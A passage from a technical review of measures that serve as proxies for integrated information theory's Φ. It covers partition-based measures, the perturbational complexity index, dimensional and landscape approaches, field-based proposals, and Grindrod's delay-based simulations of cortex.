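*Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general correction called integrated information decomposition. It builds on an earlier method for dividing the information that two sources give about a target into four amounts: what only the first source gives, what only the second gives, what both give (redundancy), and what they give only in combination (synergy). For example, if the target is on only when exactly one of two random units is on, neither unit alone gives any information about the target, but the two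 together determine it, so the information is all synergy. In the example with the outside signal, A and B give the same information about the future, so the information is all redundancy.

The decomposition extends this to systems in which both past and present consist of several parts. Whole-minus-sum information turns out to contain redundancy with a minus sign, which is why it goes negative when redundancy dominates. The revised measure adds the redundancy back:

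$$\varphi_R(\theta) = \varphi(\theta) + \min_{i,j} I(M^i_{t-\tau};M^j_t)$$

The last term is the smallest amount of information that either part's past gives about either part's present. In the example, all four combinations of past and present give 0.5 bits, so φ_R is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

Taking the smallest amount is only one possible definition of redundancy. Mutual information supplies three equations for the four unknown amounts, so researchers have to add a definition, and they have not agreed on one. For two unconnected random processes with identical statistics, the smallest-amount rule makes half of their total information redundancy and half synergy, so a measure consisting only of that synergy would wrongly indicate integration. φ_R avoids this because neither process's past gives any information about the other's present, which makes the last term zero.

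Mediano and Rosas's group tested the revised measure on a simulated network of eight groups of 32 oscillators. The measure was zero when the oscillators were out of step and low when they moved in unison, with a sharp peak in between, where groups kept falling in and out of step. A measure of complexity should behave this way, but the result doesn't show that the measure agrees with version 4.0, which nobody could calculate for 256 oscillators.

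### The partition remains

All of these measures depend on how one divides the system. Φ_E, Φ_AR and φ_R normally use the split with the lowest normalised value. Oizumi's group introduced Φ* with every unit as a separate part, but later studies have searched for its minimum partition. Values of Φ* from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

Normalisation also causes instability. In one of Barrett and Seth's test networks, the best split had a normalised value of 0.0213 and an uneven split had 0.0218, but their values before normalisation were 0.127 and 0.097. Small errors in the data were enough to make the procedure select the wrong split. With 3,000 data points, six of ten simulated recordings gave a result near the true one, but with 10,000 points only four did. Barrett and Seth concluded that it is hard to regard integrated information as a physical quantity like mass when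 it depends on a partly arbitrary rule for choosing the split.

The same instability can magnify the effect of changing the prior. Barrett and Seth adapted the version 2.0 measure to continuous variables and compared it with Φ_E on nine networks. The values were usually close, but for one network Φ_E was 0.250 and the adapted measure was 0.125, because the two distributions led to different minimum partitions.

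### Comparing the measures

In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) applied several of these measures to the same simulated systems. The simplest system had two units. At each step, each unit's new value was 0.4 times the sum of both units' previous values, plus noise. They first varied the correlation between the noise in the two units, keeping the coupling strength at 0.4, and then also varied the coupling strength.

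| Measure | More correlated noise | Stronger coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Falls below zero | Rises, then falls, if the noise is independent |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises without limit | Rises |
| Geometric integrated information | Stays the same | Rises |
| Φ* | Falls to zero | Rises |
| Integrated synergy | Falls to zero | Rises |

For normal variables, whole-minus-sum becomes negative even when the noise is weakly correlated. With a coupling of 0.4 and independent noise, it is 0.12 bits. It reaches zero at a noise correlation of 0.15 and approaches −0.74 bits as the correlation approaches 1, while the total mutual information stays at 0.74 bits. Correlated noise makes the two units more alike, so each unit's past comes closer to carrying all the information that the pair has.

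With eight units, the measures agreed somewhat better. Whole-minus-sum, Φ*, the geometric measure and integrated synergy all ranked a one-way ring highest of six networks, and every measure ranked the fully connected network lowest. But the rankings depended on the overall strength of the connections. The one-way ring scored above two networks that Barrett and Seth had optimised for Φ_E, and weakening all the connections returned those two networks to the top of the ranking.

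As the noise became more correlated, Φ* rose in random networks but fell in the two-unit system. An increase in Φ* in a brain recording is therefore not enough to tell whether the noise in different brain regions has become more or less correlated.

Mediano and colleagues judged Φ* and integrated synergy to be among the most promising measures, and whole-minus-sum too erratic for practical use. They wanted a measure to be high when a system's parts interact strongly but still behave differently. That is a reasonable standard for complexity, but it doesn't test whether a measure is close to IIT's Φ. They compared every measure using only even splits, without normalisation, so the disagreements came from the measures themselves, not from how the partition was chosen.

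### Two walkers and a spring

One might hope that integrated information would at least increase when the parts of a system interact more strongly. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, checked this on a system simple enough to solve exactly. Two particles move randomly along a line, and a spring of strength γ pulls them together. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are their displacements from their resting positions, then

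$$x_1(t+1) = (1-\gamma)\,x_1(t) + \gamma\,x_2(t) + \text{noise}$$

and the same rule with the numbers swapped applies to *x*₂.

Over short delays, both whole-minus-sum and the revised measure φ_R rose with the strength of the spring. Over longer delays the order reversed, and the most weakly connected particles had the most integrated information. When the researchers replaced one particle with the midpoint between the two, the order reversed at short delays as well.

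The reversal at the midpoint matters for brain recordings because an EEG electrode often picks up a mixture of signals from its surroundings. A researcher may therefore unknowingly compare something like a particle with something like a midpoint, and two laboratories could draw opposite conclusions about the same brain.

A stronger spring makes each particle's movement depend more on the other's position, but it also makes the two positions more alike, and these effects are hard to separate in a recording. Liardi and colleagues separated them for synergy by starting the particles from a maximum-entropy distribution, which plays the role of the uniform prior. As the spring got stronger, synergy's share of the information fell in the undisturbed system but rose at short delays after the intervention. At least in this case, using observed frequencies had hidden the effect of the interaction.

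### Proxies and approximations

Proponents of IIT have called measures of this kind approximations. Barrett and colleagues object to the word, citing the 2022 paper by Tononi, Boly and colleagues as an example of its use. By their definition, one quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and someone can put a limit on the difference between them. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's because physicists can calculate how far their predictions of a rocket's path might differ. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living because no formula connects the two, although they tend to go together.

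An estimate of Φ_E approximates the Φ_E of the process that produced the recording, and approaches it with enough data. The same estimate is a proxy for the Φ of version 4.0, which it doesn't approach however long the recording is.

Barrett and colleagues' definition is slightly stricter than their own examples. They accept estimates of transfer entropy, which measures how much one signal's past helps to predict another, because these estimates converge on the true value with unlimited data. Convergence alone doesn't limit the error in a finite recording. The measures in this section fail even the looser test of convergence.

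They reject the word partly because of the objection about memory, which would leave Φ undefined for brains. But even when φ_s has a definite value, the measures can differ widely from it. In the copying pair with 1 per cent errors, when both units are on, φ_s is about 1.93 under the original rule of version 4.0 and about 0.03 under the 2025 revision. Φ_E is 1.84 in both cases, because the recording is the same.

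The measures also represent at most two of the theory's six axioms, information and integration, according to Barrett and colleagues. For example, calculating Φ_E for one set of electrodes doesn't test whether an overlapping set has a higher value, a test that exclusion requires.

Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2017) make a more favourable case for such evidence in *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*. They analysed recordings from electrodes on the brains of six neurosurgical patients. In the main experiment, they showed a face to one eye while flashing colourful patterns to the other, so the patients sometimes saw the same face and sometimes did not. Within groups of electrodes, the researchers calculated Φ* for every subset, trying every partition, and compared the resulting patterns with what the patients reported seeing.

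The patterns of Φ* matched the patients' experiences better than patterns of entropy or mutual information did. In some patients with electrodes over areas that respond to objects, the match held across several kinds of experiment. Haun and colleagues describe Φ* as a necessary approximation because the full calculation is intractable. They propose that the results support IIT's claim that an experience has the same structure as the integrated information in the brain.

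The comparison with mutual information makes this better evidence than a simple correlation, because it suggests that the partition added something useful. But the finding fits weak IIT, which claims only a correlation, as well as it fits strong IIT. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, in *The strength of weak integrated information theory*, argue that studies using these measures test only the weak form and should not be treated as tests of an approximation to the strong one.

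Less favourable results raise the same issue. Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, studied 19 volunteers before, during and after anaesthesia. They used a variant of Φ_AR based on stochastic interaction and averaged it over 600 random sets of eight EEG channels, each small enough that they could search all 127 splits. Under general anaesthesia, integrated information fell in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second) but rose in the delta, theta and gamma bands. In deep anaesthesia, when the brain alternates between bursts of activity and near silence, integrated information was at least as high during the bursts as during waking.

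Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the high values in some bands did not match their prediction from IIT. They mention limitations of the recordings and the analysis, and the possibility that the level of integrated information doesn't fully reflect the level of consciousness. The choice of measure may partly explain the mismatch, since stochastic interaction rises when channels share a signal from elsewhere, and anaesthesia can make large areas of the brain active in unison. Because such measures are only proxies for integrated information, a defender of IIT can blame the measure for a mismatch, but the match that Haun and colleagues found also gives the theory only limited support.

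## Measures that need no partition

Some researchers have tried to measure integration without dividing the system and comparing the whole with its parts. Four proposals instead use how far a brain's response to a pulse can be compressed, how many dimensions its activity has, the landscape of states it moves through, or the configuration of a physical field.

### Compressing the response to a pulse

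The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the most widely tested of these, and Barrett and colleagues call it the most successful proxy for Φ. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculate it like this:

1. Send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull to activate one patch of cortex. Repeat this many times, and average the electrical response at 60 scalp electrodes over the 300 milliseconds after each pulse.
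2. Estimate where in the cortex the response came from. Make a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment, with a 1 wherever the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 elsewhere.
3. Compress the table and count the distinct patterns that it contains.
4. Correct the count for the size of the table and its share of 1s.

The compression uses the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which works through a string of digits and breaks off a piece as soon as it reaches a pattern that hasn't occurred before. The string 0101010101010101 gives only three pieces, 0, 1 and the rest, because everything after the first two digits repeats what came earlier. The string 0001101001000101 is just as long but gives six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and a leftover 101. If *c* is the number of pieces, *L* the number of entries in the table and *p* the share of 1s, then

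$$PCI = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}, \qquad H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A large random table would score close to 1.

The spread of the response reflects integration. If distant areas don't interact, the pulse has only a local effect and most of the table is empty. If they interact but all respond in the same way, the table is full but repetitive. Casali and colleagues found both patterns in one volunteer. The volunteer's PCI was 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the cortex in a single slow wave, but the PCI rose only to 0.23.

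The ranges across all their participants were:

| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Dreaming (REM) sleep | 1 | 0.46 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
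| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The two locked-in patients were aware but could communicate reliably only by moving their eyes up and down, so their high scores are good evidence that PCI doesn't just measure the ability to respond. The vegetative patients had periods of wakefulness but scored no higher than people under anaesthesia, which suggests that PCI doesn't just measure wakefulness either. However, the gap between the vegetative and minimally conscious patients was only 0.01, and with six people in each group, a few more patients might have closed it.

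Casarotto, Comanducci and Rosanova (2016) helped settle this with a larger study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They first checked PCI on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, then applied it to patients who couldn't. Some patients diagnosed as vegetative had high scores, and they suggest that these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't show. That is plausible given how well the index did on the people who could report, but nobody could check it by asking the patients.

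Computer models have not reproduced such a clean separation. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) describes a version of the index, on a different scale, for models of the brains of healthy people and patients. Disturbing one of 90 brain regions at a time gave averages of 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones. The standard deviations were 22 to 28, so the groups overlapped heavily. Either the models leave out something that matters for PCI, or the simulated pulses do not mimic real ones well enough.

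PCI takes little computation because it requires no search. The original method needs elaborate equipment and offline processing, but EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, offers a faster version that takes less than a second. Researchers validated it on 108 healthy people and 108 patients. PCI also doesn't require memoryless dynamics, because it describes a whole stretch of activity and doesn't use the probability of the next state given the present one.

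The pulse also makes PCI less sensitive than measures of spontaneous activity to an outside signal that makes two unconnected areas switch together. Such a signal isn't synchronised with the pulse, so averaging over repeated pulses removes most of its effect. In this respect PCI is closer to IIT's definition of causal power, which requires an experimenter to manipulate the system.

But a widespread and varied response doesn't show that a system is irreducible. Suppose one unit sends signals down many separate chains, each with its own delays and rhythm, and no signals return to it. A pulse to that unit would produce a complex pattern across the whole network, but the network's φ_s would still be zero. A high PCI in a brain is evidence of integration only because anatomists already know that the cortex has many connections running in both directions.

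PCI reflects the information and integration postulates, but leaves out most of what is distinctive about the others. For example, Casali and colleagues found that the site of the pulse made no significant difference in healthy people. This is convenient for doctors, but it means the index can't locate the border of a complex, as exclusion requires. The PCI results fit both weak and strong IIT. According to Barrett and colleagues, they arguably also fit global workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The only comparisons between PCI and Φ that Barrett and colleagues mention used an earlier version of Φ and small networks of logic gates. They also doubt that anyone would have invented PCI without some version of IIT, which counts in the theory's favour but doesn't test it.

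### Counting dimensions

Tajima and Kanai (2017), in *Integrated information and dimensionality in continuous attractor dynamics*, measure integration in deterministic systems with continuous states by counting dimensions instead of bits. Such a system usually settles into a limited set of states, called its attractor. A single point has dimension 0, a loop has dimension 1 because one number is enough to give a position on it, and a surface has dimension 2.

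Consider two variables that each lie between 0 and 1 and follow the rules

$$x_t = x_{t-1}+y_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = x_{t-1}+2y_{t-1}$$

keeping only the part after the decimal point. If *x* is 0.7 and *y* is 0.2, the next values are 0.9 and 0.1. Someone who sees both new values can work backwards to exactly one earlier state, so the uncertainty about the past has dimension 0. But someone who sees only that *x* is now 0.9 learns nothing about the earlier *x*, because for every earlier *x* there is some *y* that would have led to 0.9. The same is true of *y*. Two observers who each see one variable are therefore left with a whole square of possible earlier states, which has dimension 2.

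Tajima and Kanai define integrated information as the difference:

$$\varphi^{\text{Dim}} = \text{Dim}[\text{past inferred from separate parts}] - \text{Dim}[\text{past inferred from the whole}]$$

In this example, φ^Dim is 2 − 0 = 2. If each variable depended only on itself, each observer could usually narrow down the earlier value of their own variable to a few points, and φ^Dim would be zero.

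So far this is another comparison between a whole and its parts. The new step is to reconstruct the whole from one variable. Suppose a researcher records only *x*, and sees 0.7 followed by 0.9. By the rule for *x*, the difference, 0.2, was the earlier value of *y*. The present *y* must then be 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.1, which becomes 0.1. Two successive values of *x* are therefore enough to recover the complete state.

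Mathematicians call this delay embedding, and it works for almost any deterministic system whose parts interact. A list of enough past values of one variable traces out a shape with the same dimension as the whole system's attractor. To calculate φ^Dim, Tajima and Kanai split this list by time, for example into the latest value of *x* and the one before. Each value alone leaves one dimension of uncertainty, so φ^Dim is again 2.

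The definition therefore still includes a partition, but nobody has to search for the best one. When the list has as many values as the attractor has dimensions, every such split gives the same answer, the dimension of the attractor, so estimating that dimension replaces the search. The dimension is still hard to estimate from real recordings, which are short and noisy, and Tajima and Kanai leave the algorithm for doing so to future work.

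Delay embedding also exposes a problem for measures that compare how well a whole and its parts predict their own futures. A natural way to handle memory is to include each part's recent past in its state. In the example, however, two successive values of *x* are enough to predict every later *x*, and the same is true of *y*. Each part then predicts its own future perfectly, so integration appears to vanish even though the two variables constantly influence each other. (φ_s would avoid this, because replacing the influence of *y* with noise would still disrupt *x*.) Tajima and Kanai warn that the meaning of a spatial partition depends heavily on what counts as a state.

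Tajima and Kanai's measure gives odd results when influence runs in one direction. If *y* drives *x* and receives nothing back, φ^Dim is 2 for a reconstruction from *x*, 1 for the two variables together and 0 for *y*. They treat the highest value as marking the counterpart of a complex, so the substrate would be *x*. By that rule, a muscle that followed everything the brain did would be a better candidate than the brain. They reply that noise and the limited range of signals that muscles can follow would destroy much of the information on the way. This may well be true, but then the measure gives the right answer only because the connection is imperfect. Version 4.0 avoids the problem for the pair, since a one-way connection gives it a φ_s of zero.

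Dimension is also a very coarse measure. It doesn't change if a researcher stretches or bends the scales of measurement, which makes it more objective than most measures but also means that a faint influence usually counts as much as a strong one. If the coupling between two variables steadily weakened, φ^Dim would typically stay at 2 and then drop to 0 when the connection disappeared.

The supporting evidence comes from a related measure. In earlier work on macaques, Tajima and other colleagues estimated how many past values of one brain signal they needed to infer another. In the waking animals this number varied widely from area to area, and was higher in areas that received influences than in areas that sent them. Under anaesthesia it varied much less. The finding suggests that the dimension of brain activity is worth measuring, but doesn't test φ^Dim.

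This approach can handle memory in a recorded variable because it relies on the variable's history. But it assumes that the complete system, including everything unrecorded, is deterministic. The rigorous theorems don't cover random noise, although Tajima and Kanai report that delay embedding often works when noise is present. Their measure expresses the postulates of information and integration, and expresses exclusion by analogy. It has no counterpart to composition, and they leave the quality of experience open.

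### Landscapes of states

Another group replaced probabilities with the geometry of a system's possible futures and pasts. Esteban, Galadí and colleagues (2018), in *Informational structures*, and Kalita, Langa and Soler-Toscano (2019), in *Informational Structures and Informational Fields as a Prototype*, use equations that ecologists developed for interacting species. If *u*ᵢ is the activity of unit *i*, its rate of change is

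$$u_i' = u_i\Big(\alpha_i - u_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \gamma_{ij}u_j\Big)$$

where αᵢ is the unit's own tendency to grow, or to die out if negative, and γᵢⱼ is the support it gets from unit *j*.

Two units with α = 1 that support each other with a strength of 0.5 have four resting points, at which nothing changes: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). Any activity in both units, however small, carries the system to (2, 2). The informational structure is the network of resting points together with the paths from one to another. The informational field assigns a height to every state, so that the system always moves downhill until it comes to rest.

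Kalita and colleagues define the information in a state by following its path through this landscape. If *V* is the height, Γ₋ the path that led to the present state and Γ₊ the path that follows, then

$$ci = \int_{\Gamma_-} V\,d\Gamma, \qquad ei = \int_{\Gamma_+} V\,d\Gamma$$

Each integral is the area between the path and the level ground directly below it, and the information in the state is the smaller of the two. This measure needs no partition, transition probability matrix or uniform prior, so it works for continuous states. But the landscape isn't unique, because any height that always falls as the system moves will do, and doubling every height doubles the information. Kalita and colleagues suggest numbering the resting points by level, which fixes the height at those points but not between them.

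Kalita and colleagues still need partitions to measure integration. They divide the units into two parts in every possible way, hold each part's influence on the other at its present value, and recalculate the paths. They find the partition whose cause information is closest to the original, do the same for effects, and take the smaller of the two differences as φ. They also require every partition to change the layout of the resting points, because otherwise almost any connected system would count as integrated.

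This extra condition is strict because it detects whether one unit needs another to stay active, which is narrower than whether the units affect each other. Suppose the two units above are at (2, 2). After the cut, each receives a constant boost of 1, so the resting points are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). There are still four points with the same paths between them, so the pair isn't integrated, although each unit doubles the other's activity. Suppose instead that one unit has an α of −0.5 and stays active only because the other, which has an α of 1, supports it with a strength of 1. The dependent unit supports the other with a strength of 0.5. The intact pair has three resting points, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1.5). After a cut at (1, 1.5), there is a fourth at (1, 0), where the dependent unit stays active without its partner, so this pair counts as integrated.

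This takes no less computation than before. A system of *n* units can have 2^*n* resting points and has the usual 2^(*n*−1) − 1 two-part splits, and exclusion requires repeating everything for the subsets. Finding a suitable height function is also difficult. The 2018 version was even closer to IIT 3.0. Esteban and colleagues turned the strength of attraction and repulsion at each resting point into transition probabilities, then compared partitions with the earth mover's distance. In their four-unit example, the minimum partition for causes separated units 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, with a loss of only about 0.0002.

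The approach still assumes memoryless dynamics, since the present state fixes the whole path in these equations. With delays between units, one present state could lie on many paths, and the integrals would have no single value. The scheme has counterparts to the postulates of existence, information, integration and exclusion. Kalita and colleagues also define subsystems for composition, but calculate only φ, not a cause-effect structure or Φ.

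Researchers have made more practical use of the landscapes than of φ. *What lies underneath* (2022) describes fitting the equations to brain scans, with one unit for each of seven large brain networks, then using changes in the attractor over time to distinguish states of consciousness. Like PCI, this method could be useful even if IIT is false.

### Reading integration from a field

Barrett (2014), in *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, made the more radical suggestion that consciousness arises from information intrinsic to the configuration of a physical field. A field has a value at every point in space, as temperature does in a room, and its configuration is the pattern of those values across a region. Modern physicists regard particles as ripples in fields. Barrett argued that if consciousness is as basic a property of matter as mass or charge,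 it should depend on fields and not on units that an investigator has chosen.

All fundamental fields might have this potential, but Barrett expects only the electromagnetic field to support complex experience. The strong and weak nuclear forces hardly reach beyond an atomic nucleus, and gravity only attracts, so it can't build intricate structures by itself. Electromagnetism acts over long distances, both attracts and repels, and underlies chemistry and biology. Neurons would still be essential because they sustain a complex field. Cutting connections changes that field, so Barrett rejects earlier field theories on which a slab of cortex could lose its outgoing connections and still contribute to experience as before.

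The usual analysis assigns a photodiode one bit of information. The electrons in its wire fluctuate among a great many states, and each setting of the diode rules out countless other patterns of the surrounding field. The amount of information in the field would not be one bit, and it wouldn't depend on whether anyone describes the diode as a switch.

A formula for fields would solve several problems. It would apply directly to continuous values, with no grainings to compare. If it used only the field's present configuration, it would need no distribution over past states, so memory would not matter. Barrett and Mediano suggested that such a formula might be the only way to solve the problems of memory and continuous states, and Barrett and colleagues repeated the suggestion about memory in 2026.

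No such formula exists, so it is unknown how much computation it would require or whether it would avoid partitions. In IIT, integration means that a whole has something its parts lack, and a formula for fields would have to express this. Barrett and Mediano point out that it would also have to determine where one system ends and another begins, which seems to require a non-arbitrary way of measuring differences between configurations. Barrett guessed in 2014 that thermodynamic entropy might work better than the entropy of information theory, which concerns an observer's knowledge, but he didn't develop the idea.

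He also required that the result not depend on the observer's units, orientation or position. Relativity makes this requirement harder to meet for a formula that uses a single instant, because observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous. Even with a formula, nobody could record the brain's electromagnetic field in enough detail to apply the formula directly.

The main objection from within IIT is that causal mechanisms would lose their central role. In version 4.0, to exist is to have cause–effect power, and a system's experience depends on what it would do from states it isn't in. A formula that used only the present configuration would ignore both. Under such a formula, a device that reproduced the electromagnetic field of a waking brain for an instant would have that brain's experience for that instant, regardless of what produced the field or what happened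 next. Proponents of IIT would presumably reject this for the same reason they deny that a computer simulating a brain is conscious.

Barrett and Mediano accept that their suggestion would change the foundations of the theory, shifting it toward mapping physical structure onto the structure of experience. They argue that mechanisms would still matter, because only a system with complex mechanisms can enter many complex configurations. But this makes mechanisms a cause of the conscious state instead of part of it. The existence postulate would have to change, as would the parts of the information and composition postulates that refer to causes and effects. Integration and exclusion might survive in spatial form, but nobody can tell without the formula.

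## Simulated cortex with signal delays as an alternative account

Barrett would deal with memory by using only the present configuration of a field, whereas the Oxford mathematician Peter Grindrod and his colleagues treat the time that signals take to travel between neurons as essential to consciousness. They simulate large networks with these delays and look for patterns of response that extend across the network and over time, without cutting the network into parts. The delays make the system non-Markovian, but a simulation can include them directly because the dynamics do not have to be reduced to a one-step table.

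Grindrod has compared this approach with IIT and with quantum theories of consciousness. He asks how each of the three applies to a brain developing from infancy to adulthood, and what evolutionary advantage consciousness gives. The second question is awkward for IIT because a feed-forward system with a φ_s of zero can behave exactly like a conscious one, so natural selection can't favour integration for its effect on behaviour alone. A proponent could answer that feedback may produce the same behaviour with fewer neurons.

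### The model and its actual size

Grindrod and Lester's *Cortex-Like Complex Systems* (2021) describes the cortex as a network of networks. About 10 billion neurons form about a million columns, small bundles of about 10,000 neurons each that run through the layers of the cortex. Each neuron connects to roughly three-quarters of the others in its column, but links between columns are sparse. In the model, the columns lie on a square grid, and a few connections join randomly chosen neurons in adjacent columns. A full-size version would have about 75 trillion connections.

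Grindrod and Lester give each connection its own delay, drawn at random from a range of real numbers. A neuron fires when a strong enough signal reaches it, unless it is still recovering from its last firing. The average delay is about as long as the recovery period, so by the time a spike has travelled to another neuron and back, the first neuron can be ready to fire again. They expect the exact equations for firing to matter little as long as those include a recovery period.

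The simulations have been much smaller than the cortex:

| | Columns | Neurons per column | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | about 10 billion |
| Largest simulation | 1,024 | 10,000 | 10.24 million |
| Example used to illustrate the clusters | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.05 million |

The largest simulation had about a thousandth as many neurons as the cortex and ran on SpiNNaker, a computer with a million processing cores designed for simulating neurons. *Cognition and Consciousness Entwined* (Grindrod and Brennan, 2023) refers to simulations of "the whole cortex", a phrase that fits their design better than their size. IBM simulated 64 million neurons in 2019, but with the same delay on every connection.

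Even one column is far beyond IIT's methods. A delay on SpiNNaker can last up to 144 time steps. To make the dynamics memoryless by adding past states to the present one, an investigator might need 144 on–off units for each neuron, or 1.44 million for a column of 10,000. The number of rows in the probability table would have more than 433,000 digits. If the delays could take any real value, then generally no finite number of on–off units would be enough.

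### Why the delays matter

The approach began with single columns, which Grindrod and Lee (2017) simulated in *On strongly connected networks with excitable-refractory dynamics and delayed coupling* as groups of neurons in which signals can get from any neuron to any other. After an initial spike, such a group can keep firing without further input because signals circulate around loops of neurons.

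If one loop takes 12 milliseconds and another takes 17.3, each repeats regularly, but the combined pattern repeats only after more than two seconds. Describing it takes two numbers, called phases, which give the position in each loop. A column contains a vast number of loops, but most do not add a phase of their own. Some are so short that the spike returns while the neuron is still recovering, and others interfere with one another. The column ends up with *k* phases, each advancing at its own speed, like the hands of a clock.

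Grindrod and Lee found that *k* grows only as the logarithm of the number of neurons, *n*. Grindrod and Brennan put *k* at about 10 for a column of 10,000. If the relationship is exactly proportional, then

$$k(n) = 10 \times \frac{\log n}{\log 10{,}000}$$

Doubling the column to 20,000 neurons would raise *k* only to about 10.75, whereas two separate columns of 10,000 would have 20 phases in total. A single column of 10 billion neurons would have 25 phases, but the same neurons split into a million columns would have 10 million. Grindrod and his colleagues conclude that a brain with limited space and energy should evolve many small columns of similar size.

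The rule doesn't explain why columns have 10,000 neurons. Columns of 100 neurons would have five phases each, which gives 500 million for the whole cortex, 50 times as many as with columns of 10,000. Something else must stop columns from being that small. Grindrod and Brennan mention a "minimum viable size" but don't derive it.

Grindrod and Brennan also report that *k* falls sharply when all the delays are equal. Suppose signals can travel from neuron A to neuron B through either C or D. With delays of 3.1 and 4.6 milliseconds on one route and 2.2 and 6.9 on the other, the signals arrive after 7.7 and 9.1 milliseconds. If every delay is one step, both arrive after two steps, and B can't respond to them separately. A network with equal delays has many such simultaneous arrivals. They consider this a basic flaw in IBM's TrueNorth chip, which updates all its neurons on each clock tick.

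Grindrod (2018), in *On human consciousness*, wrote that the behaviour "simply collapses" if the delays are whole numbers or all equal to one, but Grindrod and Lester wrote only that it "may collapse somewhat" if the delays are multiples of a basic interval. The weaker claim fits their method better. SpiNNaker works in time steps, so their largest simulation probably used whole-number delays, although with many different values.

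This result bears on IIT because, in the theory's standard examples, every influence takes exactly one step. If Grindrod and his colleagues are right, such networks lack much of the variety that delays give a brain. But more variety doesn't necessarily mean more integration, so a count of phases can't stand in for Φ. The copying pair has equal delays, and under the original version 4.0 its φ_s was as high as its intrinsic information allowed. In Leung and Tsuchiya's simulation, Φ fell to about a fifth of its value when the delays became irregular, at least when they compared states a fixed interval apart.

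### The search for modes

To find out how a whole network responds, Grindrod and Lester stimulated it in many different ways and grouped the results. In their illustrative example, the procedure was:

1. Choose one neuron in each of the 1,024 columns to watch.
2. Stimulate one watched neuron at regular intervals of length *p*. It fires each time unless it is still recovering.
3. Record when each watched neuron fires within the interval, relative to the average for all of them. This is its firing phase.
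4. Repeat the run with a different watched neuron as the target, until each has had a turn. This gives 1,024 runs.
5. Measure how much the firing phases differ between every two runs.
6. Group similar runs together.

If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the phases of watched neuron *i* in two runs, the distance between the runs is

$$d(a,b) = \sum_i \min\big(|a_i-b_i|,\; p-|a_i-b_i|\big)$$

The second term accounts for phases wrapping around. If the interval is 20 milliseconds and a neuron fires at 19 milliseconds in one run and at 1 in the other, its phases differ by 2 milliseconds, not 18.

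They grouped the runs with Ward clustering, which starts with each run in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the differences within clusters. It ends with all the runs in one cluster, so the researcher has to choose where to stop. The procedure divides the runs into groups, not the neurons. It needs only 523,776 distances for 1,024 runs, so nearly all the computation is in the simulation.

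Clustering always produces clusters, even from random data, so Grindrod and Lester added a significance test. They replaced 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the distances with values drawn at random from the full set, or shuffled all the distances, and then clustered again. The clusters from the original distances were tighter than those from the altered ones. The difference was greatest with 50 to 100 clusters and disappeared above about 300. Grindrod and Lester call the clusters modes, and illustrate the result with 8 large clusters that divide into 24 smaller ones.

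The test shows that the distances have some structure, but not that the responses fall into distinct groups. Suppose 1,000 responses were spread evenly around a ring. Ward clustering could still cut the ring into 50 arcs of about 20 neighbours. Distances within each arc would be small, because responses close to the same response are also fairly close to each other. Shuffling the distances destroys this regularity, so the ring would pass the test. The real responses could also vary continuously, since stimulating neighbouring columns may well produce similar responses. A better test would compare the real clusters with clusters from smoothly varying responses.

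The recording also uses only one neuron to represent each column of 1,024, and that neuron's single firing phase can't describe a column with several independent phases. In the largest simulation, Grindrod and Lester recorded two neurons per column of 10,000, although they suggest that 10 to 100 would be typical.

### Columns as clocks

If a column behaves like a clock with about 10 hands, a simulation can use that clock in place of the column's 10,000 neurons. Brennan and Grindrod (2023) did this in *Generalised Kuramoto models with time-delayed phase-resetting for 𝑘-dimensional clocks*. With this substitution, a model of the whole cortex would have about 10 million variables instead of at least 10 billion.

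Between signals, each phase advances at its own constant speed. If φ is the list of a clock's phases, ω the list of their speeds and *t*₀ the time of the last reset, then

$$\phi(t) = \phi(t_0) + \omega\,(t-t_0)$$

with each phase starting again from zero after a full turn. When a particular phase reaches a set value, the clock sends a signal to one of its neighbours. After that connection's delay, the signal arrives and resets all the neighbour's phases to fixed values. Nearby clocks are more likely to have a connection than distant ones.

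Brennan and Grindrod simulated 10,000 clocks with five phases each on a laptop. That corresponds to 100 million neurons, ten times as many as in the largest neuron-level simulation and a hundredth of the cortex. To look for modes, they used only 100 clocks, disturbed a different one in each of 100 runs, and clustered the responses, allowing for small shifts in timing. They describe the resulting clusters as a demonstration that one could define modes in this way and "not a proof of their existence". They rely on the significance test from the neuron-level model for reassurance, but that test can't show that the two models have the same modes. One could check this by building the same network in both forms, stimulating the same columns, and seeing whether the same runs cluster together.

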